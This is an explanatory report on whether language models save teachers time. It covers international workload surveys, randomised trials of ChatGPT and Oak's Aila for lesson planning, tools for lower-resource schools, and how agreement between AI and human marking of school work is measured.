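# Language models as assistants to teachers: time saved, lessons changed and the limits of replacement

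## The proposal and how teachers spend their working time

Language models are AI systems that are trained on text and can write, summarise and answer questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Many teachers now use them, mostly for work outside the lesson itself, such as writing plans, quizzes, worksheets, letters to parents and school reports. Education ministries, the UN agency UNESCO, some teaching unions, researchers and AI companies have argued that these tools should take over part of that work so that teachers have more time and attention for their pupils.

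Supporters usually put the argument in a single sentence, but it contains five claims:

1. A teacher can hand a task to a language model and get back something usable.
2. The teacher saves time, even after checking and correcting the result.
3. The saved time goes to pupils.
4. Pupils benefit from it.
5. The teacher's skill and role survive the change.

Any of these can fail while others hold. The net time saving is the time a task took without AI minus the time spent prompting, checking and correcting with it. If a worksheet takes 40 minutes by hand, and the teacher spends 5 minutes on the request, 10 on reading the draft and 5 on repairs, the net saving is 20 minutes. If checking and correcting the draft takes 35 minutes, the teacher saves no time, however good the finished worksheet is. Even when teachers do save time, pupils may not benefit. A teacher who gets home an hour earlier benefits,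 and that may be reason enough to use the tool, but it is not the benefit the proposal promises.

Much of the disagreement about AI in schools comes from people using the same words for different things. *Automation* here means having AI do a task with little or no human work. *Augmentation* means using AI so that a teacher does the job better or faster while remaining responsible for it. *Replacement* means having AI, or AI with less qualified staff, do a job that a school used to employ a teacher to do. AI can augment a job while automating a task within it. For example, a history teacher might choose a source for a lesson, have a model rewrite it for pupils with a lower reading age, and give the result a quick read. The teacher still decides what the lesson is for, teaches it and is responsible for it. If the school then gave the model's materials to an unqualified assistant and did without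 the history teacher, that would be replacement, even though the software was the same.

In its Digital Education Outlook, OECD (2026) argues that AI tools made for education can "augment human teaching and tutoring while preserving teachers' agency". Its strongest evidence is that pupils of inexperienced tutors learned more when the tutors had such a tool, but a tutor's job is much narrower than a class teacher's. Corporate Maldives' *OECD Report*, a news summary of the Outlook, describes teachers as defining the learning goals, guiding the AI and stepping in where their judgement is needed. One chapter, *A conceptual framework for teacher-AI teaming in education* (2026), distinguishes between replacing, complementing and augmenting a teacher's *competence*. This distinction is finer than whether teachers keep their jobs, since a teacher could stay in post while the tool supplied more and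 more of the competence.

### A teacher's week

How much time language models could save teachers depends on how teachers spend it now. The widest comparison comes from the 2024 Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS), for which the OECD questioned 280,000 lower secondary teachers in 55 countries and education systems, as Sparks (2025) reported in *How U.S. Teachers' Job Satisfaction Stacks Up Against Their Global Peers'*. The OECD's *The demands of teaching*, which covers the workload results, reports that full-time teachers spend on average about 43% of their working time teaching, 14% planning lessons, 9% marking and 6% on general administration. The rest goes on meetings, parents, clubs, training and other tasks. Teaching reaches half of the total only in Finland and the French Community of Belgium, and it is under a third in Japan, Singapore and Shanghai.

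The OECD calculates the 43% by dividing teaching hours by the sum of the hours teachers report for each task. TALIS also asks teachers for their total hours, and the task hours can add up to more than that total, which makes teaching's share look smaller. *Japan's Teachers Work Longest Hours in OECD* gives weekly averages of 22.7 hours for teaching, 7.4 for lesson preparation and 3.0 for administration, out of a total of about 41. Teaching is a little over half of that total.

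National figures for England and the United States fall between the two estimates. In the Department for Education's survey *Working lives of teachers and leaders*, teachers in England reported working an average of 46.9 hours a week in 2025 (50.1 for full-time teachers), including 21.9 in the classroom. Six in ten spent at least half their hours on work other than teaching (72% in secondary schools and 49% in primary). In the United States, full-time public school teachers worked an average of 52.0 hours a week in 2020–21, including 25.2 delivering instruction, according to *Average weekly hours for teachers* from the National Center for Education Statistics.

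| | Hours worked per week | Hours teaching | Teaching as share of week |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average, 2024 | about 41 | 22.7 | 55% |
| England, 2025 | 46.9 | 21.9 | 47% |
| United States, 2020–21 | 52.0 | 25.2 | 48% |
| Japan, 2024 | 55.1 | 17.8 | 32% |

More recent American surveys found similar totals. The research organisation RAND surveyed 829 public school teachers in early 2026 and found that they spent an average of roughly 50 hours a week on teaching and school-related work, according to NEA News' *Is Teacher Stress Declining?* (2026). *Teacher Well-Being, Pay, and Intentions to Leave in 2025* (Steiner, Levine and colleagues, 2025) put the previous year's figure at 49 hours, ten more than teachers' contracts required. The figures for individual tasks are older. Education Week (2022) reported medians of 5 hours a week for grading and feedback, 5 for planning and 3 for general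 administration.

All of these numbers depend on what teachers remember and choose to report. TNTP's *Teachers' Time Use* (2025), a review of dozens of American sources by an education nonprofit, found estimates of the working week from about 35 hours to more than 50, and warned that recall is less reliable than a diary filled in at the time. Its rough breakdown of working time, with at least 40% spent on instruction and about 20% on planning, is still close to the other breakdowns.

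Planning, marking and administration, the written work that a language model might do, together take up 29% of teachers' working time by the OECD's figures. A tool that cut the time spent on all three by a quarter, after allowing for the time teachers spend checking its output, would free about 7% of a teacher's time, or some three hours in a 41-hour week. Surveys and trials have produced their own estimates, but this simple calculation suggests how large a saving is plausible without using the model in lessons themselves.

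Teachers' work outside the classroom ranges from filling in forms to discussing with colleagues why a class keeps getting fractions wrong, so not all of it is waste. Teaching takes up a low share of working time in both Japan and Singapore, but for different reasons. Japanese teachers spend 5.2 hours a week on administration and 5.6 on extracurricular activities, both far above the average. In Singapore, according to the OECD, larger classes let teachers spend fewer hours in front of pupils, and schools put much of the difference into joint lesson planning, curriculum design and training. Jackie Kraemer of the National Center on Education and the Economy, an American nonprofit, told Sparks that countries with less classroom time take a broader view of the teacher's role.

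Teachers are more likely to say they spend too much time on administration than on lesson planning. In England, 71% of teachers and middle leaders told the Department for Education that they spent too much time on general administration, and 4% too little. For lesson planning, 41% said too much, 41% about right and 16% too little. Across OECD countries, administration takes the least time of teachers' four main tasks, but it is the one they most often name as a source of stress. It is named by 52% of teachers, compared with 40% for marking and 35% for lesson preparation. In Portugal and the Flemish Community of Belgium, more than three-quarters name it, although teachers there spend under three hours a week on it. The OECD suggests that teachers may see paperwork as getting in the way of their real job, however long it takes. If so, a tool that removed one hour of paperwork could improve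 morale more than one that removed two hours of planning, and a count of hours saved would not show this.

### Which tasks suit a language model

Written preparatory work suits a language model for several reasons. A teacher can describe the task in a few sentences (a ten-question quiz on photosynthesis for 12-year-olds, say), and the result is also text. Quizzes, lesson plans and letters home follow conventions, and the models' training text contains a great many examples of them. The work does not depend on seeing the room or hearing what a pupil has just said. The teacher also has time before using a draft to spot an error, throw the draft away or ask for another. In a live lesson, by contrast, the teacher has seconds to respond, much of the information is in faces and voices, and a mistake reaches pupils at once. In both cases, the model lacks knowledge of the particular class unless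 the teacher supplies it.

Labour economists call a task routine if someone can do it by following explicit steps, which a programmer could write down for a machine to carry out. Copying attendance figures into a register and marking a multiple-choice test are routine in this sense. Supporters of the proposal often use the word more broadly. The Corporate Maldives summary, for example, refers to "automating routine tasks such as lesson planning and resource preparation". Lesson planning is not routine in the economists' sense, even though teachers do it every week, because a good plan depends on what this class misunderstood on Tuesday and which pupils will give up if the first question is too hard. Some marking also requires judgement, such as deciding whether a muddled paragraph has a good idea in it. The OECD describes planning and marking as fundamental to the profession and places clerical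 work in a separate category.

Language models learn from examples and do not need explicit steps, so they can produce a passable lesson plan when earlier software could not. A drafted plan already contains choices about what to explain first, which example to use and what to leave out, so a teacher who uses one hands over some of the judgement as well as the mechanical work. The teacher can overrule those choices, but has to notice them first. Whether this is a loss depends partly on whether planning is the core of teaching or a preliminary to it, which is disputed.

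What teachers actually hand over fits the account of written work fairly well. The best figures come from Teacher Tapp, an app that puts three multiple-choice questions a day to more than 10,000 teachers and weights the answers to match the school workforce in England. Wespieser, in *From novelty to normal*, reports what between 8,000 and 10,000 of them answered in November and December 2025. Only 12% had never used AI for schoolwork. Among those who had, the uses were as follows:

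| Task | Share of teachers who have used AI for schoolwork |
|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 54% |
| Quizzes | 50% |
| Marking | 46% |
| Test materials | 45% |
| Letters to parents | 41% |
| School reports | 39% |
| Lesson delivery | 11% |

Primary teachers, who plan across many subjects, leaned towards lesson plans (61%) and reports (55%), and secondary teachers towards quizzes (64%).

These percentages count anyone who uses AI for the task, however rarely. When Teacher Tapp asked about the most recent lesson, only 14% of teachers had used AI to plan it, 13% in part and 1% completely. Wespieser takes this as a sign that teachers use AI as a starting point and not as a substitute for professional judgement. The tiny share of lessons planned completely with AI supports that reading, though the low total may also mean that many teachers have tried the tools but use them only now and then. Occasional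 use also limits the average time saved. If AI saved ten minutes on each lesson planned with it, and teachers used it for one lesson in seven, the average saving would be less than a minute and a half per lesson.

More than half (56%) of the teachers who did not use AI doubted the reliability of its information, and 35% thought it would save no time because they would have to check what it produced. Only 19% cited a lack of confidence.

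### Who makes the case, and why

Much of the official interest comes from a shortage of teachers. In England, recruitment to postgraduate training for secondary teaching was nearly 40% below target in 2024/25, and 9.6% of teachers left the state sector in 2022/23, according to the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER, 2025). One Giant Leap's *From ABCs to AI* cites OECD figures showing that 47% of lower secondary principals said in 2022 that shortages were hindering instruction, up from 29% in 2015. In the United States, nearly 30% of middle school teachers under 30 said in the TALIS survey that they planned to leave within five years, compared with an average of 20% across countries.

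Reducing teachers' workload might help retain them if workload is driving them out. NFER advises school leaders to streamline administrative tasks to improve recruitment and retention, and alongside this advice it cites a trial result on faster lesson planning with ChatGPT. The English education ministry is spending £23 million on a testbed for AI in schools and will judge it partly by its effect on teacher workload, according to Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*.

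Language models may be only a limited remedy for teacher shortages. In RAND's *Teachers' Stress, Burnout Continue to Outpace Those of Other Working Adults* (2026), 52% of American teachers named managing pupils' behaviour among their main sources of job-related stress. About a third named each of low pay, long hours beyond the contract and administrative work. A model that drafts worksheets does nothing about pay, and its effect on behaviour is at best indirect. It could help with the hours and the administration, but these are probably not teachers' largest complaints.

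Teaching unions are mainly concerned with workload. The two big American unions, the National Education Association and the American Federation of Teachers, fund the RAND survey. In England, Daniel Kebede, general secretary of the National Education Union, called teachers' workload "a national disgrace" in the union's *Working lives of teachers and leaders report shows staff overwhelmed by workload*. A union and a ministry can both want AI to save teachers time but disagree about how to use that time. A union sees it as a reason to shorten the working week, while a ministry short of staff may hope to run the same schools with the people it has. AI companies have the most obvious interest, because schools are a large market that they have already partly entered. Four in five teachers in England use Microsoft's Outlook and more than one in five use Gmail, which means many schools have AI functions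 in systems they were already paying for.

Researchers have sometimes been quick to draw conclusions about teachers from results about models. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 35 people with teaching experience pairs of short written exchanges about primary-school maths problems, without telling them that one tutor in each pair was an AI system. The raters preferred the AI tutor on empathy, conciseness and how it guided the pupil towards an answer; its lead on engagement was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that language models could reduce the load on human teachers. But the pupils in both sets of exchanges were AI simulations, the raters saw only five turns of each exchange, and nobody measured a teacher's workload. The experiment is evidence for only the first of the five claims, that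 a model can do one piece of the work well in writing.

### How much evidence there is

The most useful studies for the later claims can attribute a difference to the tool. The clearest design is a randomised trial, which assigns people or schools at random to use a tool or not. Quasi-experiments compare groups formed in some other way and try to rule out rival explanations. A team at Stanford University has been counting both kinds of study. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed 818 papers relevant to AI in schools and judged that 20 gave strong causal evidence. In a November 2026 update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues added 32 papers published between October 2025 and June 2026, bringing the total to 52.

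Of 868 newly added papers, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments. A language model did the first screening for quality, researchers then read the 97 papers that passed, and about a third of those met the standard. The team acknowledges that the automatic screening may have excluded good studies, and that the collection consists mainly of preprints, so it can miss work published only in journals.

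Only 12 of the 52 papers examine tools for educators, while 42 examine tools for students; two papers count in both groups. Fewer than 12 study schoolteachers using language models, because "educators" includes tutors and the March review included some older kinds of AI, such as programs that analyse lesson transcripts. The update added four educator studies, all randomised trials, two of which involved people teaching or supporting school-age pupils.

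## Lesson planning and teaching materials

Teachers in England use AI for lesson planning more than for any other task, and planning is one of the few parts of teaching for which randomised trials have measured the time saved. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds and publishes trials in English schools, has backed two of them. One tested ChatGPT with science teachers in 2024, and the other, published in October 2026, tested Aila, a planning tool made for English schools.

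### One lesson, step by step

A teacher might use a general chatbot to plan a Year 5 science lesson (ages nine to ten) on why we have day and night. The chatbot starts with an empty text box, and the shortest workable request is one line asking for an hour's lesson on the topic for that year group. A better request adds what only the teacher knows: the class has already learned that the Earth is a sphere, six pupils read at the level of a seven-year-old, the school has torches and globes but another class has the laptops, and the lesson should end with a five-question quiz.

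Within a minute or so, the model returns a few pages, typically with an objective, opening questions, an explanation, an activity in which groups shine a torch at a turning globe, a worksheet, and a quiz with answers. Much of this will be usable.

The teacher then has to read the draft with the class in mind. The worksheet may use "axis" and "rotation" before anyone has explained them. The plan may allow five minutes for an activity that will take this class fifteen, because the children have to find the torches and agree on who holds the globe. Many children think the Sun goes round the Earth, and the draft may leave no time to correct this. If the school teaches the seasons next term, the teacher has to cut any paragraph on the tilt of the Earth. The teacher must also check the facts, since models still make mistakes.

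The model can make some of these repairs itself if the teacher asks for changes such as shorter sentences in a worksheet. Others, such as correcting the timings, are quicker to do by hand. Poet and Aston report in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that teachers in the ChatGPT trial who adapted materials successfully usually specified a reading age, because ChatGPT's default style was too dense for many pupils in the first years of secondary school. Teachers rarely asked for changes to the first draft, although Poet and Aston say that doing so made a big difference to the result.

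### How Aila differs from a general chatbot

Oak National Academy, a government-backed body that provides free lesson materials for the English national curriculum, launched Aila in September 2024 (Searle, 2024, *Understanding the 'Ai' in Aila*). A teacher planning the day-and-night lesson picks a year group, subject and topic, and Aila offers activities and a learning objective based on the national curriculum. Learn Sheffield's *Aila* lists what the finished package contains: a lesson plan, editable slides, quizzes for the start and end of the lesson, and worksheets. The plan includes sections for key terms, prior knowledge and common misconceptions. The teacher can use the misconceptions section to address the idea that the Sun goes round the Earth.

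Aila uses a general language model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o when Oak National Academy described the tool for a government record. Oak's software searches its bank of lessons for ones on similar topics and adds them to the teacher's request, so the model has examples that teachers and subject experts have designed and tested. With this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, a draft should be closer to what English schools teach pupils of the relevant age, and in a more sensible order, than one based only on the model's training. The draft can still be wrong, because the experts who reviewed the lessons in the bank have not reviewed it.

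Oak designed Aila so that the teacher agrees to each section before moving on, and deliberately ruled out making a lesson "at the touch of a button". At each step the teacher can ask for changes, such as a harder version or more detail. This makes Aila slower than it could be, but it gives the teacher a chance to catch a poor explanation before it reaches the slides and worksheets. Oak expects teachers to use Aila for lessons they must create from scratch or adapt for a particular class, rather than for every lesson.

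Aila's bank of lessons covers the national curriculum, but it doesn't include the school's own scheme of work or information about which pupils struggle to read. Teachers have to supply those details whether they use Aila or a general chatbot. A general chatbot accepts almost any request in any format, which may be one reason many teachers in the Aila trial preferred other AI tools.

Building a tool on existing lessons also raises the question of who owns them. In November 2026, *Row over claim Oak used copyrighted content to build AI tool* (Kenney, 2026) reported claims that Oak had used copyrighted materials, which publishers provided during the pandemic, to develop Aila without their permission. Oak replied that the Publishers' Association had not identified any specific materials whose copyright Oak had infringed.

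### The ChatGPT trial

The National Foundation for Educational Research evaluated both trials. For *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (2024), Roy, Poet and colleagues followed 259 science teachers of Year 7 or Year 8 (ages 11 to 13) from 68 secondary schools for ten weeks in the summer term of 2024. The researchers randomly assigned whole schools because science teachers often plan together and might have passed ChatGPT's materials to colleagues in the other group. Teachers in half the schools had ChatGPT and an online user guide by the consultancy Bain & Company. The researchers asked teachers in the other half to avoid all generative AI (AI that produces text or images on request).

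Each week, the teachers recorded in an online diary how long they had spent preparing the lessons they had just taught. This included work on evenings and weekends but not marking or administration. The main result covers only weeks six to ten because the researchers expected that ChatGPT might slow teachers down while they learned to use it. In those weeks, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, compared with 81.5 minutes in the comparison group, a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31%.

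These minutes cover only part of each teacher's job, about five hours of teaching a week. Teachers used ChatGPT for only about a third of those lessons, usually for one or two activities rather than the whole lesson. They mostly asked for questions, quizzes and ideas for activities, and their use fell over the weeks. NFER's *Using ChatGPT in lesson preparation* attributes occasional use mainly to many teachers already having resources and to the free version of ChatGPT, which could not make images and restricted formats.

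Some teachers used the saved time for other planning, marking or administration, and some simply worked less. Others were not trying to save time, so measuring the minutes saved would not capture any benefit to their students. One used ChatGPT to simplify explanations and lower the reading age of texts for a low-attaining class, and thought that "students are getting a better deal from the same planning time".

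Poet and Aston report survey answers from 68 ChatGPT users, 75% of whom agreed that ChatGPT had a positive effect on their planning. Only 35% agreed that it had helped them engage their pupils, and about half had no view. Over three-quarters of the ChatGPT group said they would keep using it, typically for only some lessons.

#### Did the materials get worse?

Teachers could have saved time by accepting poorer worksheets. To test this, the researchers had experienced science teachers rank lesson resources from both groups without knowing how they were made. The rankings showed no evidence of a difference in quality.

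That result is weaker than the one on time. The study plan, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* by Roy, Aston and colleagues, called for a panel of five to rank 40 resources. If 20 came from each group, the comparison could reliably detect only a large difference, roughly one where the average resource from one group beat four in five from the other. Teachers sent in fewer resources than the researchers had hoped, and they chose which ones to send, so the panel probably saw their best work. EEF's *Teachers using ChatGPT* therefore advises caution about the finding. The panel also ranked the resources after teachers had made any edits, which is the right way to test teachers working with ChatGPT but shows little about the quality of ChatGPT's unedited drafts.

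#### An old model and a sensitive measure

The teachers used ChatGPT 3.5, the free version when the researchers designed the trial. By early 2025 free users had some access to models that could make images and edit formatted documents, and today's models are several generations newer. Repeating the trial with today's models would remove two of the teachers' complaints and might find more use and a larger time saving. But many science departments would still have a full set of slides for each topic and need little new material.

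The preparation time teachers report also depends a good deal on when and how researchers ask. Before the trial, the teachers said they spent about two hours a week preparing these lessons. In weeks six to ten, the comparison group, which had no AI, reported 81.5 minutes, over half an hour less. Researchers had first asked about preparation done in the latest full week, while the diary covered preparation for lessons taught that week, and workloads change in the summer term. The change in the question or the season seems to have affected the figure more than ChatGPT did. Both groups answered the same questions in the same weeks, however, so the difference between them is still informative.

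### The Aila trial

The Aila trial was larger and covered more subjects. It measured preparation time for all subjects over ten weeks in the autumn term of 2025, among 464 teachers of pupils aged seven to eleven in 108 primary schools. EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that teachers with Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation, compared with 3.3 hours in the comparison group. EEF's press release gives the saving as 49 minutes. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's resources to be no worse than the comparison group's.

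| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Summer 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
| Teachers (schools) | 259 (68) | 464 (108) |
| Lessons counted | Science, ages 11–13 | All subjects, ages 7–11 |
| Weekly preparation, comparison group | 81.5 minutes | 199 minutes |
| Weekly preparation with the tool | 56.2 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Saving | 25.3 minutes (31%) | 49 minutes (about a quarter) |
| Share of lessons prepared with the tool | About a third | About 7% |
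| AI allowed in the comparison group | None | Anything except Aila |

A saving of 49 minutes is a quarter of these teachers' planning time, but less than 2% of the average teacher's working week in England. The share of the week is so small partly because even the comparison group spent less than half as long on preparation as the OECD average for lower secondary teachers.

The gains were largest for teachers who were new to the profession, less confident in their subject or teaching knowledge, or more confident with technology. The ChatGPT trial found the same pattern for subject knowledge and technology, which makes it more credible than a subgroup result from a single trial. The larger gain for new teachers also makes practical sense, because an experienced teacher can make small changes to last year's lesson on day and night, while a new teacher has to build one. Tes reported in *Oak's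 AI tool cuts planning time but mixed views on effectiveness* (2026) that newer teachers were also more likely to create plans with Aila. However, a teacher who is unsure of the science may save the most time on drafting but find the draft hardest to check.

In the Aila group, 81% of teachers tried the tool, but use declined over the ten weeks. Although Aila saved time, fewer than one in five felt that it had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning. EEF suggests that many were already confident planners when the trial began. Saving time without changing teaching may suit a school that only wants to cut workload. Most teachers fitted Aila around their existing way of planning, and many adapted its materials before using them in class. EEF still warns schools to consider whether a tool encourages teachers to hand over all their planning, and how that might affect their expertise.

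The teachers who took part were also not typical. According to NFER, they had to expect to make at least some resources from scratch during the term, and could not already be regular users of Aila. Almost all said they spent too much time on lesson planning, compared with 41% of teachers and middle leaders in the Department for Education's national survey. A school that buys a complete scheme of lessons would probably save less time.

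### How 7% of lessons could save a quarter of the time

Teachers saved 49 minutes a week with Aila, which at first seems inconsistent with their using it for only 7% of lessons. If every lesson took equally long to prepare, those lessons would account for about 14 of the comparison group's 199 minutes of weekly preparation. Aila could then have saved at most 14 minutes a week, even if it had eliminated all preparation for those lessons.

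The ChatGPT trial has a milder version of the same puzzle. The third of lessons planned with ChatGPT would account for about 27 of the 81.5 minutes of preparation. To save 25.3 minutes, ChatGPT would have had to remove over nine-tenths of the preparation for those lessons, although teachers typically used it for only one or two activities in each.

**Lessons planned from scratch take longer.** The simplest explanation is that some lessons take longer to prepare than others. If a primary teacher gives 20 to 25 lessons a week, the average lesson takes eight to ten minutes to prepare, which is plausible only if most lessons come largely ready-made. 7% of those lessons is 1.4 to 1.75 a week, so Aila would have to save 28 to 35 minutes on each to reach the weekly total of 49 minutes.

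The reported saving is large but not implausible. In research published by Oak National Academy, a secondary teacher said that planning a lesson from scratch usually took about half an hour, but five to ten minutes at most with Aila. Saving 20 to 25 minutes on each lesson made with Aila would come to 28 to 44 minutes a week, which is more than half, and perhaps nearly all, of the reported saving. However, this estimate relies on one teacher whom Oak chose to quote, and it assumes that teachers would otherwise have planned the same lessons from scratch.

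Teachers recorded their planning time in their own diaries, knowing which group they were in and that the tool was meant to save time. Those with Aila may have remembered their planning as a little quicker than it was, while those without it may have been more conscious of the hours they were putting in. If the first group under-reported by 15 minutes a week and the second over-reported by the same amount, the apparent saving would grow by 30 minutes. In their plan for the ChatGPT trial, Roy and colleagues noted that volunteers were likely to be well disposed to AI, and that being told not to use it might demoralise the comparison group. EEF gave both trials' results a high security rating, its measure of how far a finding can be trusted. The rating reflects good design and delivery, but these do not remove this kind of error, because random assignment does not affect how accurately teachers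 recall their planning time.

**Teachers used other tools, or used Aila more than they recorded.** Both groups could use other AI, and chance alone should have made that use about equal. But being in the Aila group may have prompted teachers to try AI more widely, and they may have found they preferred ChatGPT and saved time with it. The 7% figure also comes from the diaries. A teacher who used Aila to sketch a lesson on Monday and reused its worksheet and quiz format on Wednesday and Thursday might have recorded only one lesson, though all three took less time.

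EEF found that teachers who used Aila more often also saved more time, even after leaving out the first week and the half-term break. This is evidence that Aila caused some of the saving, but it is not decisive. Teachers were not randomly assigned to use it more or less, and enthusiasts may both use a tool more and remember it more favourably.

Of the three explanations, EEF's account best supports planning from scratch, which EEF describes as Aila's main function and something teachers did not often need to do. But EEF offers this as a reason for the low use of Aila, and does not show that the few lessons made with it produced the whole saving. Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?*, go further, writing that "the entire saving came from just 7% of lessons". Their guest John Roberts, Oak's interim chief executive, also credits the time that new teachers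 save when planning from scratch. This reading is reasonable, but the diaries could have produced part of the same result, and EEF itself calls for more research into what teachers use Aila for. Recording preparation time separately for each lesson and checking it against Aila's logs would help to settle the question.

If the saving comes mainly from planning lessons from scratch, it has a limit. A teacher who already uses Aila for all of those lessons cannot save another 49 minutes by using it for twice as many lessons, because the others take only a few minutes each to plan. Further savings would have to come from smaller jobs. By 2026 Oak National Academy was also inviting teachers, on its *AI experiments* page, to use Aila to make a glossary, a task or a quiz for a lesson they had already planned.

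### What the comparison groups could use

The 31% result from the ChatGPT trial and the 24% result from the other trial are not directly comparable, because the trials addressed different questions. The ChatGPT trial was designed to compare ChatGPT with teaching as it was before these tools appeared, so teachers in the comparison group could not use any generative AI. The trial report acknowledges that this was no longer normal practice even in 2024, because many teachers were already experimenting with the tools. The 31% is therefore an estimate of what a teacher gains by moving from no AI to ChatGPT.

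Teachers in the Aila trial's comparison group went without Aila but could still use other AI tools. Only 12% of teachers in England had never used AI for schoolwork by the end of 2025, so many in that group probably planned some lessons with ChatGPT or something similar. The result is therefore closer to an estimate of what Aila adds in schools where teachers can already use AI. That estimate is more useful to a head teacher deciding whether to promote another tool, but a large benefit is harder to show against this comparison. The Aila group might have saved more than 49 minutes compared with teachers who used no AI.

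NFER's information sheet for schools, *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila*, told both groups in the trial to avoid Oak's main website, which may have worked in Aila's favour. About a third of teachers in England use Oak's products at least every six months, and they can normally download finished lessons from the site for free. During the trial, teachers with Aila could still draw on Oak's lessons through the tool, while the comparison group had to look elsewhere. The rule made Aila's effect easier to isolate, but it also removed what may be its closest competitor. It remains unknown how much time Aila saves teachers who are free to use a ready-made Oak lesson.

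The next EEF trial, *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, will run from February to May 2027 in conditions closer still to ordinary teaching. It will involve teachers in colleges with students aged 16 to 19. Some departments will get short practical guidance on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and the others will continue with whatever AI they already use. The trial will test whether guidance helps teachers who already have AI. It will again use weekly diaries to measure planning time, along with lesson observations and samples of materials.

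### Planning tools in schools with fewer resources

English teachers who do not use AI still have textbooks, shared slides and free online lessons. Where such materials are scarce, a planning tool may help more by improving what teachers can offer a class than by saving them time.

Microsoft Research India developed Shiksha Copilot with the Sikshana Foundation, an Indian education charity, for teachers in government schools in the state of Karnataka. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2025) studied its use by 1,043 teachers in *Teacher-AI Collaboration for Curating and Customizing Lesson Plans in Low-Resource Schools*. A small team of curators, 23 in the study, first uses the model to produce lesson plans in English and Kannada, the state's main language. Teachers then adapt a plan to their own class, again with AI support. A person has therefore reviewed each basic plan before a teacher opens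 it, whereas in Aila the teacher is the first to read the new draft.

Teachers who used Shiksha Copilot reported less planning time, less stress and a move towards activity-based lessons. They also used it to write the plans their administrators require, so some of the time saved was on documentation that may have had little to do with how well they taught. Staff shortages and other administrative duties limited how far teaching changed. These findings come largely from the teachers' own accounts rather than a randomised trial, so they are weaker evidence on time saved than the English results.

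The NIETE programme in Pakistan brought AI-generated lesson plans to 341 public schools with 4,044 teachers and nearly 98,000 pupils. According to EdTech Hub, teachers in these schools relied almost exclusively on the textbook before the programme began. A plan aligned with the national curriculum might change their lessons substantially, even if preparation took longer. But the programme also included digital training and classroom coaching, so comparing schools before and after it could not isolate the effect of the plans.

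## Marking and written feedback

Marking is a more common source of stress for teachers than lesson planning, but handing it to a language model carries different risks. A teacher can throw away a poor worksheet before any pupil sees it, whereas a mark is a judgement on one child's work, and often the teacher can only check it by marking the work again.

### From mark scheme to mark

To mark an answer, a language model needs the question, the marking criteria and the pupil's work. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) gives an example from a mock GCSE, the exam that most pupils in England take at 16. Pupils had to find the highest common factor of 84 and 126. The mark scheme gives one mark for a correct method, such as breaking either number into primes, and one for the answer, 42. The software sends the model the question, the mark scheme,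 an image of the pupil's handwritten working and a one-line instruction to return a mark. In this example, the pupil drew factor trees and circled 42. The model and both human examiners gave two marks out of two.

Written feedback works in much the same way, except that the model is asked to write comments, which a teacher may then approve, edit or reject. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined what 117 school and university teachers did at this step. The teachers labelled each short answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and a model drafted a comment to match. They sent 78% of the 1,349 drafts unchanged, and about half of the teachers never edited one. Those who edited tended to shorten the draft.

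The high approval rate may mean that the drafts were good, which is plausible because the teacher had already decided whether the answer was right. It may also mean that teachers stopped reading closely. The logs record what teachers sent, so they can't distinguish between the two.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest test of a machine marker is exact agreement, the share of pieces to which it gives the same mark as a person. This treats a near miss and a wild error alike, and it can flatter a marker that plays safe. Suppose a teacher and two machine markers score ten essays from 1 to 5:

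| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Marker A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Marker B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Both markers match the teacher on four of the ten essays, so exact agreement is 40% for each. Marker A is useless because it gives every essay a 3, but it still comes within one mark of the teacher on eight of them.

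Quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure in this research, separates the two. The first step is to square the gap between the marks on each essay and take the average. Squaring makes a gap of two marks count four times as much as a gap of one. The average is 1.2 for Marker A and 0.6 for Marker B. The second step is to work out what the average would be if someone shuffled the machine's marks and dealt them out to the essays at random. Shuffling makes no difference to Marker A, so its figure stays at 1.2, while Marker B's rises to 1.8. Kappa is one minus the first figure divided by the second:

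- Marker A: 1 − 1.2/1.2 = 0
- Marker B: 1 − 0.6/1.8 = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means identical marks, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Trained people disagree with each other, so a kappa of 1 is not a realistic target. In the GCSE study, two qualified examiners marked every answer independently. Their kappa was 0.84 in maths but 0.65 in English, where the task might be to write a story about an unexpected visitor. A machine is usually expected to agree with people at least as closely as people agree with each other, a standard that *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) takes from earlier work on automated scoring.

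A model can agree with examiners more closely than they agree with each other without marking more accurately than they do. If one examiner is slightly generous and another slightly harsh, a model whose marks fall between theirs will be closer to each of them than they are to each other. A model can also score well on this measure by repeating a mistake that human markers share.

### Tests on school work

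The GCSE study is the most favourable large test on school work. It covers 32,534 answers to 328 questions, some of them handwritten.

| Subject | Kappa between the two examiners | Best model's average kappa with each examiner |
|---|---|---|
| English Language | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Maths | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Small, cheap models marked about as well as large ones, and marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120. However, the researchers work for Medly AI, and the answers came from the company's mock exams. The English result rests on only eight questions. Some models consistently marked essays harshly, which matters if a school compares their marks with a teacher's.

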